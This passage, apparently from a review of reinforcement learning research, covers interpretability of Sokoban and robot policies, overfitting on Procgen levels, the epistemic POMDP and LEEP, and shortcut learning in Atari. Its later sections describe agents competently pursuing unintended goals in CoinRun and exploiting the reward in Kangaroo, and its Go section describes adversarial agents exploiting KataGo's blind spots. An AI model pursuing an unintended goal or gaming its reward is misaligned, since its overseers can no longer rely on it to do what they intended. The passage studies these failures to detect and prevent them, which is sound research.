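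Next, they designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved 90% to 99% of the first type of level by taking the long route, and 56% to 81% of the second type by pushing the box along the long route, depending on the layer they edited. With random patterns of similar size, the average rates were between 4% and 34%. The random results varied widely and the levels came from only 25 designs of each type, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall difference.

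In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on standard difficult levels. They fitted probes for four concepts, then edited the activations to change what each probe predicted. The prediction score in the table is the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe.

| Concept | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
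|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Editing the next box and the agent's direction had little effect. From the prediction scores alone, someone might have concluded that the network relied on both nearly as much as on the boxes' directions, and on the next box at least as much as on the agent's direction.

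The 7.1% for the agent's direction is much lower than the rates of 90% and more that Bush and colleagues obtained for a similar concept, but the experiments differed. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at once, in levels with a readily available alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and suggest that the activations for other squares still contained contradictory information.

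*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the probe itself was another reason for the low score. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that most had their own meaning, so they could read the plan without probes. For example, some channels are active at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They classed 59 channels as "path channels", which hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action 53.2% of the time. The best comparable figure for the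 earlier probe was 20.7%, because it had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the agent's movement.

Once the researchers knew what the channels represented, they could also interpret the weights between them. Some weights start a short stretch of path next to each box and each target. Others extend the path by one square in the same direction or, more weakly, around a corner. Walls contribute negative values, which spread back along a path and cancel it if it leads nowhere. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. To check this, the researchers removed the weights between the channels for "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

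This weakens the argument that neural policies are opaque because the reasons for an action lie in the future and so can't be found in the policy. Someone who asks why this agent is pushing a box down can follow the planned path to a target. The account is still partial, because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the channels outside the plan also did some damage. In 2024, they reported with low confidence that the network did not search by comparing plans, because they could find no representation of a plan's value. But a year later, they described competing paths and activations that work somewhat like values.

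They report finding the same mechanisms in four other networks of the same design. However, this design makes the networks easier to interpret because every channel is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking for features automatically

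Inspecting channels by eye works only if individual channels are meaningful. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why inspection often fails for robot policies that take a camera image and a language instruction. Such a policy represents many more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several quantities, and one quantity, such as what the gripper is doing, is spread over several coordinates.

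A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It learns to rebuild the policy's activations from more features than there are coordinates, with a penalty for using many features at once. For example, it might rebuild 500 coordinates from 4,000 features, with only 20 active at any moment. If this works, each feature tracks one quantity.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to an agent that puts shapes into buckets according to a rule. It compares features with human-defined concepts, such as which bucket the agent selected, and measures each feature's precision. If a feature is active in 50 decisions and the agent selects a certain bucket in 45 of them, the feature's precision for that bucket is 90%. Like a probe's score, precision measures correlation, and only editing the feature could show that the agent uses it.

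Some networks may use few units to begin with. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave Atari agents image-processing layers with fixed random weights. In a version of Pong without randomness, the next layer used only one to three of its 64 units, compared with 55 to 64 when the image layers were trained. When Norton removed the active units, the agents played no better than at random. This is to be expected if the other units were silent, because the rest of the network would then receive no information about the game. Three units are easier to examine than 64, but researchers still have to work out what each one represents.

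### Labour and foresight

The fullest of these accounts took a great deal of work. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected 96 channels one by one in a Sokoban network with 1.29 million weights and four possible actions, even with two earlier studies of the same design to build on. Mini and colleagues searched 128 channels for a single goal and still missed some of the mechanisms behind it. The work gets easier once someone has worked out what to look for, and Taufeeque and colleagues could label channels automatically in their four other networks. Sparse autoencoders may save more labour, but people still have to name the features and test them.

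The work would be easier to justify if it revealed failures before they happened, but so far researchers have mostly studied failures they already knew about. Mini and colleagues chose their network because others had already seen it go to the wrong place, and they predicted when it would do so from distances in the maze, not from its activations. Greydanus and colleagues added the misleading pixels themselves. They did infer from a saliency map that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, but did not report testing the agent against a different opponent.

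The Sokoban work came closest. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones it had trained on by replacing its final layers with probes. It solved long zig-zag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however long it was allowed to compute. They had not foreseen this failure and found it by trying larger and larger boards. By 2025, they knew which weights extended a path, so they could repair the failure without retraining. Multiplying those weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares.

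## Why success on training levels does not carry over to new ones

Neural policies often fail on larger levels, as the Sokoban network did. They also often fail on new levels that are the same size as their training levels and come from the same generator. Researchers have measured how many training levels are needed to prevent this, and Ghosh and colleagues have proposed an explanation that would also apply to policies that are not neural networks.

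### How many levels it takes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) designed mazes in which agents collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. The best possible total is 2.1. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents reached 2.1 on their training mazes in all four cases, so their training returns did not show how well they would generalise. On new mazes, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

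The researchers also tested how much the networks could memorise. They reversed the sign of each object's reward with 50% probability in each training maze, and kept the same signs whenever that maze came up again. Agents could not tell from an object's appearance whether to collect it, so they could do well only by memorising each maze. They scored 2.1 on training sets of 10 or 100 mazes and 2.0 on a set of 1,000, but below zero on new mazes.

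However, a network that can memorise a lot may still generalise well, depending on whether its built-in assumptions fit the task. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the image, which suits a task where an object is worth the same wherever it is. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, they scored 2.0 on new ones, compared with 1.6 for non-convolutional networks. Larger convolutional networks memorised the randomised mazes at least as well as the non-convolutional networks and still generalised better on ordinary mazes.

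At the time, many researchers tested Atari agents on the game they had trained on, with some added randomness, such as sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. This catches agents that have learned a fixed sequence of moves. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents which did badly on new mazes still scored highly on their training mazes when the researchers repeated a quarter of the agents' actions or moved their starting points. The agents had memorised the mazes well enough to recover from small disturbances. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope with new levels.

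*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives more detailed measurements for CoinRun and for mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents solved. Only the maze agents had memory.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
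| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |

An agent that had mastered 100 CoinRun levels failed on a third of new ones. The gap between success on training levels and on new ones nearly closed with 16,000 training levels in CoinRun, but the mazes required about 128,000. These results are for the larger of two networks. With 500 training levels, the larger network solved 80.3% of new CoinRun levels and the smaller one 70.5%, so the larger network generalised better even though it had more room to memorise.

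OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* describes agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each of 16 games. The agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels. The same happened in a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, where the average score on training levels rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. The CoinRun researchers suggest that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, because easy levels teach skills that the agent needs in hard ones.

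Training on more levels can help if a generator is available, but it is impractical when each level is expensive, as it would be for a robot that has to train in real buildings. It also helps only with the kind of level the generator makes. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so no number of these levels would show an agent that the goal is the coin rather than the right-hand end. Agents trained on them run past the coin when researchers move it.

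### How agents compare with random play

Recent papers still use Procgen's 200-level protocol, including *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), which trains agents from recorded play, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). But a score on new levels means little unless we know what an agent would score by choosing actions at random. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) makes this comparison for eight games, using PPO agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps.

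He also compared the same trained policy under sampling, where the agent draws each action according to the policy's probabilities, and greedy play, where it always takes the most probable action. The table gives average returns on new levels for five of the games.

| Game | Random play | Trained policy, sampling | Trained policy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
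| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained agent scored five times as much as random play when it sampled actions from its policy's probabilities, but only half as much as random play when it acted greedily, always taking the most probable action. Greedy play did better in FruitBot, so neither rule is always best. Keshari checked the code of 11 earlier projects that tested agents on new Procgen levels, and all of them sampled when testing agents of this type. In nine, the test code did not explicitly set a rule.

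The clearest failure to generalise was in the game Heist. An agent earns 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so its average score gives the share of levels it completed. The trained agents completed about 29% of new levels, while random play completed about 32%. Agents trained for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel, averaged 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on new ones. They did no better than chance on new levels, which cannot be seen from their generalisation gap of 3.94 alone.

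These agents were weaker than those from standard training, and Keshari had only six per game at 8 million steps. However, these limitations probably do not explain the Heist result. He notes that the return on new Heist levels also ended near 2 in the original Procgen experiments, which is close to what random play earns.

### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

An opponent can search for a policy's weak points, which a level generator does not do. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes agents trained to beat KataGo, a program that combines a neural network with search and plays Go far better than any human. The agents won by exploiting blind spots rather than by playing well. The best-known attack lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, and it beat one version of the program in 97% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*,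 Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and none held against newly trained opponents. KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, after which the original opponent never won, but with further training that opponent won up to 92% of games. Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders produced a version that lost 81% of games to a new attacker, which was trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defence. This defence gave partial protection, as the attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the program did eight times as much search, according to the project's web page on *Iterated adversarial training*. Replacing the convolutional network with another type, a transformer, did not remove the weakness either. These programs' strength against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to how they would handle an unusual one, even when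 it used a trap that people can easily learn to avoid.

### The zookeeper's map

Ghosh and colleagues ask why an agent trained on too few levels does badly on new ones from the same generator. Their example is a robot that has to find and feed the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are.

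With enough practice, the robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo correctly. Following the map then works 100% of the time and looking through the windows only 95%, so reinforcement learning teaches the robot to follow the map. In a new zoo, the handwriting on the map is different and the robot may misread it. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but nothing in its training encourages that, because the windows were the worse choice in every training zoo.

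The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But the robot has trained on too few maps to read every new one correctly, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it, much as it would be without a map. Ghosh and colleagues therefore say that limited training makes a fully observed task implicitly partially observed at test time.

### The epistemic POMDP

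Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by considering every version of the task that might be the real one. Each version, M, is a complete Markov decision process that covers all levels, including those the agent has never seen. A prior P(M) gives the probability of each version before training. The training levels provide evidence D about transitions and rewards, which rules out the versions that contradict it and leaves a posterior P(M | D). The remaining versions match on the training levels but may differ on new ones. In the zoo example, they are different ways of reading maps that all give the right answer in the training zoos.

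The epistemic POMDP is a game built from this posterior. ("Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited data.) An episode goes as follows:

1. Draw one version M from P(M | D).
2. Let the agent play the whole episode under M's transitions and rewards.
3. Show the agent the usual state s at each step, but never tell it which M was drawn.

The full state of this game is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. The game is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, even though each version M is fully observable on its own.

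The main result is that, for any policy π,

return of π in the epistemic POMDP = expected return of π at test time, given D

Given the evidence D, the probability that the real task is version M is P(M | D). A policy's expected test return is therefore its average return across the versions, weighted by these probabilities. The epistemic POMDP draws versions with the same probabilities, so the policy's expected return there is the same. So the policy that solves the epistemic POMDP also has the best expected return on the real task.

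The theorem holds only if the real task is drawn from the prior. If the prior is wrong, a policy can do well in the epistemic POMDP and badly at test time. The theorem also does not specify how to choose a good prior, though one option is to favour tasks that a short program can describe.

The argument also applies to policies that are not neural networks. A decision tree or a short program that someone chose because it earned the most reward on 200 levels could make the zookeeper's mistake. If programs generalise better, it must be because the choice of language or the preference for short programs rules out bad guesses about new levels.

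### Guessing a label

In a partially observable task, the best policy generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory may have to act at random. A guessing game shows how much this can matter. The agent has to name what is in a picture. Each wrong guess lowers the reward by 1, and the agent keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. For a new picture, the training data leave two possible labels, "shirt" with probability 0.8 and "coat" with probability 0.2.

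An agent with memory can work by elimination, guessing "shirt" first and then "coat" if that is wrong. It makes one mistake 20% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.2.

An agent without memory has to use the same probabilities for every guess. Let q be the probability that it guesses "shirt". If each guess is right with probability p, the average number of wrong guesses before the first right one is (1 − p)/p. Here p is q if the answer is "shirt" and 1 − q if it is "coat", so the average cost is

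0.8 × (1 − q)/q + 0.2 × q/(1 − q)

The 20-guess limit barely changes this unless q is close to 0 or 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/q² = 0.2/(1 − q)², so q/(1 − q) = √0.8/√0.2 = 2. The best choice is q = 2/3, which gives an average of 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 wrong guesses. In general, the best agent without memory guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability.

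An agent that always guesses "shirt" is right on its first guess 80% of the time. The rest of the time it repeats the same wrong guess 20 times, so it makes 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong guesses on average.

| Strategy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| "Shirt", then "coat" | 0.2 |
| "Shirt" with probability 2/3 on every guess | 0.8 |
| "Shirt" with probability 0.8 on every guess | about 1 |
| Toss a coin for every guess | about 1 |
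| Always "shirt" | 4 |

Yet training favours an agent that repeats itself. In training, the agent can learn the correct label of every picture, so it can give that label every time without penalty and never has to learn what to do after a wrong guess. This would do no harm if the agent had only one guess per picture, as in ordinary image classification, because "shirt" would be the best guess for a new picture as well. In reinforcement learning it is a problem because the agent can repeat a mistake within the same episode.

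Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to label 10,000 pictures of clothing, with ten possible labels. It learned to label the training pictures, but when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. They compared it with an agent that switched to random guesses after one mistake and another that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones.

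### Why adding randomness is not enough

Because repeating a mistake does so much harm, one option is to make every policy a little random. PPO often already includes a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each state.

Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a branching path where the agent chooses between left and right 20 times. Given the evidence, the goal is equally likely to be at the end of the all-left path or the all-right path. After a wrong ending, the agent returns to the start without remembering what it tried. The best policy chooses its first turn at random and then keeps turning the same way. It can do this without memory because its position shows which way it turned first. This policy reaches the goal on half of its attempts.

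A policy that always turns left never reaches a goal on the right. A policy that chooses its first turn at random, then has a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each of the other 19 choices, reaches the goal on only 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 7%, of its attempts. A policy that makes every turn at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. The agent needs a lot of randomness at the first choice and none afterwards, but a general reward for entropy encourages randomness at every choice.

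This proves only that generic randomness can fail. In the CoinRun experiments, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved performance on new levels more than penalising large weights or randomly masking parts of the image did. Increasing the reward for entropy helped about as much. Ghosh and colleagues also describe special cases in which rewarding entropy produces exactly the right policy.

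Keshari's results for Miner and Heist provide little support for the theory, even though the policies did much worse when they always took the most probable action. His figures imply that this greedy play also earned only about 1.2 on the training levels of both games, while sampling earned about 7.5 in Miner and 4.4 in Heist. Uncertainty about new levels cannot explain a failure on familiar ones, and incomplete training seems a likelier cause. Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may repeat a failing route where random play would eventually reach the goal, but he did not isolate the cause.

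### Four linked policies

Ghosh and colleagues show that training a separate policy for each plausible version of the task and then combining them can also fail. Suppose there are two equally likely versions. In one, pressing a red button gives a reward of 1 and pressing a blue button gives −2, and in the other the buttons are swapped. Doing nothing gives 0. A separately trained policy would always press the button with the positive reward in its own version. But an agent that doesn't know which version it is in, and can't remember the result of its last press, gets an average of −0.5 per press, whichever button it chooses. Its best policy is to do nothing, which neither trained policy would do.

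The policies therefore have to take account of each other during training. Ghosh and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well a single policy π does when it has to act in all n versions. If π₁ to πₙ are policies for the separate versions, then

return of π ≥ average return of the πᵢ in their own versions − C × average disagreement between the πᵢ and π

The constant C is √2 · r_max/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the size of the largest reward. Disagreement is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the states that πᵢ visits. The bound is high when each policy does well in its own version and one policy can imitate them all.

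Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), turns this into a training procedure:

1. Make four new training sets by drawing levels at random, with replacement, from the original ones. With 200 original levels, each new set of 200 contains about 127 different levels, some of them more than once. The four sets stand in for four versions of the task.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO.
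3. For each action in a given state, take the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to it. Rescale these numbers to add up to 1. The result is the linked policy.
4. While training each policy, subtract a penalty for its divergence from the linked policy.
5. At test time, use the linked policy.

Suppose three of the policies turn left with probability 0.9 and the fourth with probability 0.2. The highest probability is 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, which rescales to 0.53 and 0.47. Averaging would give left a probability of 0.73. If all four policies turn left with probability 0.9, the linked policy does too. Unlike a general reward for entropy, the maximum rule therefore makes the agent act more randomly specifically where the four policies disagree.

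The theorem motivates LEEP but does not guarantee that it works. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and four policies, the penalty weight should be at least 3,500 under the theorem. Ghosh and colleagues used a weight of 1, chosen by trying four values on the Procgen game Maze, and left out the theorem's square root. They describe four resampled sets as a crude approximation to the posterior. Because the policies have no memory, LEEP can't learn to use a process of elimination.

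LEEP was tested on four Procgen games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps, with 200 training levels and five runs per game. On new levels, it scored clearly higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish, where its results varied less between runs. Its generalisation gap was smaller than PPO's in all four games. LEEP's four policies together used the same amount of play as PPO, so its higher scores did not come from more experience.

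The difference was clearest in Maze with only 50 training levels. PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

Several comparisons suggest that each part of LEEP matters. In Maze, four policies without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so some of the benefit came from having several policies. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead of taking the maximum also gave worse results. Distral, a similar method designed for learning several tasks at once, sped up learning on the training levels but did not generalise as well as LEEP.

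These results support the theory more directly than the fall in Keshari's greedy scores does, but they come from only four games and from the paper that proposed the algorithm. Beating PPO in Heist may also be less impressive than it sounds, since Keshari's PPO agents did no better than random play there. Some related evidence comes from 2023 work by Zisselman and colleagues, cited by Keshari, that used a different method. It improved results on new Procgen levels by having agents take exploratory actions at test time.

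LEEP does not make a policy easier to interpret. Its linked policy combines the outputs of four networks, each as hard to interpret as the single PPO network, so explaining an action means examining four times as many weights. Disagreement between the networks might indicate that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, but it would not show what any network had learned.

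## Shortcuts and unintended goals

The zoo robot fails because it misreads a map it was right to use. A policy can also fail because it relies on a cue that only happened to correlate with the right action during training. Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, contains such a cue.

In Pong, the agent and a game-controlled opponent each move a paddle up and down and try to hit a ball past the other. To return the ball, the agent must move its paddle to the height where the ball will arrive. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the agent can also do well by copying the opponent's height.

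### Three kinds of failure

Suppose someone changes Pong so that the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball is coming towards the agent, and a trained agent's score drops. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent has lost its competence. The change has led to states it can't handle, and its paddle moves aimlessly.
- The agent relied on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. Its paddle now goes to the height of the motionless opponent.
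- The agent competently pursues the wrong goal. For example, it may have learned to keep rallies going, so it returns every ball but never tries to score. This is goal misgeneralisation.

These explanations can overlap. "Shortcut" describes what a policy relies on, while the other two describe what happens when circumstances change. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle may play no better than chance once the paddle is invisible. An agent that learned to head right in CoinRun, because the coin was always there in training, still moves skilfully when the coin is elsewhere but goes to the wrong place.

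The score alone can't separate the three, so an experiment has to change one thing and record what the agent does.

| Suspected failure | What to change | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost competence | The appearance or rules, with cue and goal still linked | The agent plays badly with no consistent aim |
| Shortcut | The link between the cue and what matters | The agent's actions follow the cue |
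| Wrong goal | The places of the intended and suspected goals | The agent skilfully reaches the suspected goal |

### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball in Pong. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. They think the paddle is the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen. Copying the opponent works nearly as well as following the ball, so the reward does little to make an agent prefer the ball.

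Saliency maps of their PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of agents that play properly. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the same agents did no better than random play. The maps had shown which objects mattered but not how the agents used them. Greydanus and colleagues had formed a similar suspicion about their own Pong agent from a saliency map, but such maps can't confirm it.

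Hiding the opponent leaves the agent with an unfamiliar one-paddle screen, so a better test is to freeze the opponent while the ball approaches the agent. This keeps everything visible and breaks only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for this test. On Pong's scale from −21 to 21, PPO fell from 18 to −15 and DQN from 19 to −15. IMPALA, a method that gathers experience on many machines at once, fell only from 9 to 6. It was weaker to begin with, but it seems to have depended much less on the opponent.

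These results fit the shortcut explanation well. To confirm it for a neural policy, researchers would still have to check that the agent's paddle goes where the frozen paddle is. With a readable policy, they can read the policy itself to see which quantity it uses.

### How a tree exposed the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut while studying agents of their own design, which they call SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A concept bottleneck forces a model to base its output on quantities that people have named. A SCoBot has two of them, one for objects and one for relations between objects, and produces an action as follows:

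1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, and position in the current and previous frames. In most of the experiments, this information came almost without error from the console's memory. A SCoBot could also use a model that detects objects in the image.
2. Functions chosen by people compute relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed.
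3. A policy selects an action from these named quantities. It starts as a small neural network trained with PPO, and an algorithm called VIPER then copies it into a decision tree.

In a skiing game, for example, the decision tree steers right in one state because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. This led the researchers to study how the opponent moves and then test agents with the opponent hidden.

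The tree's readability depended on having relations, such as the distance between the paddles, as inputs. With only raw positions, it would have had to approximate that distance through many separate tests on each paddle's height. Removing the relations lowered the tree agents' scores in six of nine games, but made a significant difference to the neural versions in only one, because a network can compute distances from positions.

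SCoBots also let people delete objects or relations before training. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that deleting the distance between the paddles could stop an agent from using the shortcut, but they tested a more drastic fix, removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots without such guidance, so the shortcut was unnecessary for a high score. They could also play against the invisible opponent.

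In another of their examples, the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points in total. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. This is not goal misgeneralisation, because the agents pursue exactly what the reward favours, whereas in Pong the reward was fine but the agent's way of earning it was fragile. Adding a reward for moving towards the baby kangaroo led SCoBots to complete the level.

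### Making the games easier

Blüml and colleagues looked for similar problems in other Atari games. They mostly made games easier or changed details that shouldn't matter, because an agent's failure on a harder version might only reflect the extra difficulty. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations of 33 games, made by changing values in the console's memory as a game runs.

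They also tested people on 15 games, with one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. There were probably 128 participants, or eight or nine per game. The paper gives the number as 134 in one place but 128 elsewhere, and its appendix explains that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, for example of people who had stopped actively playing.

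The table gives scores before and after five of the changes. The agents had no further training on the variations.

| Variation | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all traffic stands still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
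| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random-play score from each result and calculate the percentage change. Random play earns about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO fell from 38.6 points above random play to 5.6, a loss of about 85%. IMPALA lost about 10%.

By this measure, human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was the most robust of the deep agents but still lost more than half its performance in 10 games. SCoBots, whose policies are trees over named objects and relations, lost less than 30% in nine games. Their policies don't use colours, so recolouring the ball could not affect them. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses for every kind of object-centric agent, so giving an agent a list of objects is not enough to prevent these failures.

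Some of the 13 human gains are not very impressive. In Pong, people's score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, which counts as a 55% gain, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). PPO and the participants both lost badly after the change. The gains in Kangaroo and Freeway are much clearer.

One variation per game is also a small sample. In the Freeway variation in the table, PPO failed and IMPALA did slightly better than in the original game. In another, which stopped the cars at the edge, PPO improved from 31 to 39 and IMPALA fell from 33 to 11. A researcher who tested only one of these variations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the agents.

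### Is "simpler for humans" a fair test?

People have several advantages in this comparison. They know before they start that the colour of a ball rarely matters. A sample information page from the study includes the rules of Freeway and a description of the change ("All cars are stopped"), though the researchers also asked participants to identify the modification. People keep learning as they play, whereas the agents' weights stayed fixed. Participants always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

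An agent trained on one fixed game has no evidence about which of the game's features could change. If the ball has always been the same colour, using that colour to find it is a reasonable policy. Kirk and colleagues describe this problem, in which training does not determine what to do in the new task. People solve it using outside knowledge that the agents were not given.

Some of the variations are also questionable simplifications. Blüml and colleagues define a simplification as a change that doesn't lower human scores, yet they count the new Ms. Pac-Man maze as one even though human scores fell by almost a third, a drop they suggest fatigue may have contributed to. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys makes the climb safer but also removes a main source of points for an agent that has learned to punch them. The collapse to zero may show only that the training reward favoured punching.

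Freezing the opponent in Pong, on the other hand, leaves the agent's task intact. The ball is still visible and bounces as before, and the agent can return it in the same way. If the change ruins an agent's play, the agent was relying on something it did not need. This holds whether or not a person finds the new version easy, and whether or not the agent could have learned not to rely on it.

The tests therefore seem fair for finding out what a policy depends on, but not for comparing intelligence. Although Blüml and colleagues define intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to such simplifications, they go too far in treating all the failures as proof of shortcuts. PPO's performance in Breakout could have collapsed because the policy no longer recognised the ball, which is closer to lost competence than to a shortcut.

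### Moving the coin

In all these Atari tests, agents mostly stopped playing well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) looked for agents that stay competent but pursue an unintended goal. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

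The researchers counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as a case of goal misgeneralisation. An agent can also touch the coin by accident if the coin lies on its route, so they estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was moved, the agent did not seek it out and continued to the right past it. It still collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent would get the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. *CoinRun* suggests that the remaining 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards. Without the baseline, the 59.13% could be mistaken for partial success at pursuing the coin.

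Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the changed environment:

p_agent(τ) = sum over possible rewards R of P(R) × P(τ | the agent pursues R)

p_device(τ) = sum over possible policies d of P(d) × P(τ | the agent follows d)

p_agent models the agent as pursuing some goal, and p_device models it as following an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under p_agent than under p_device.

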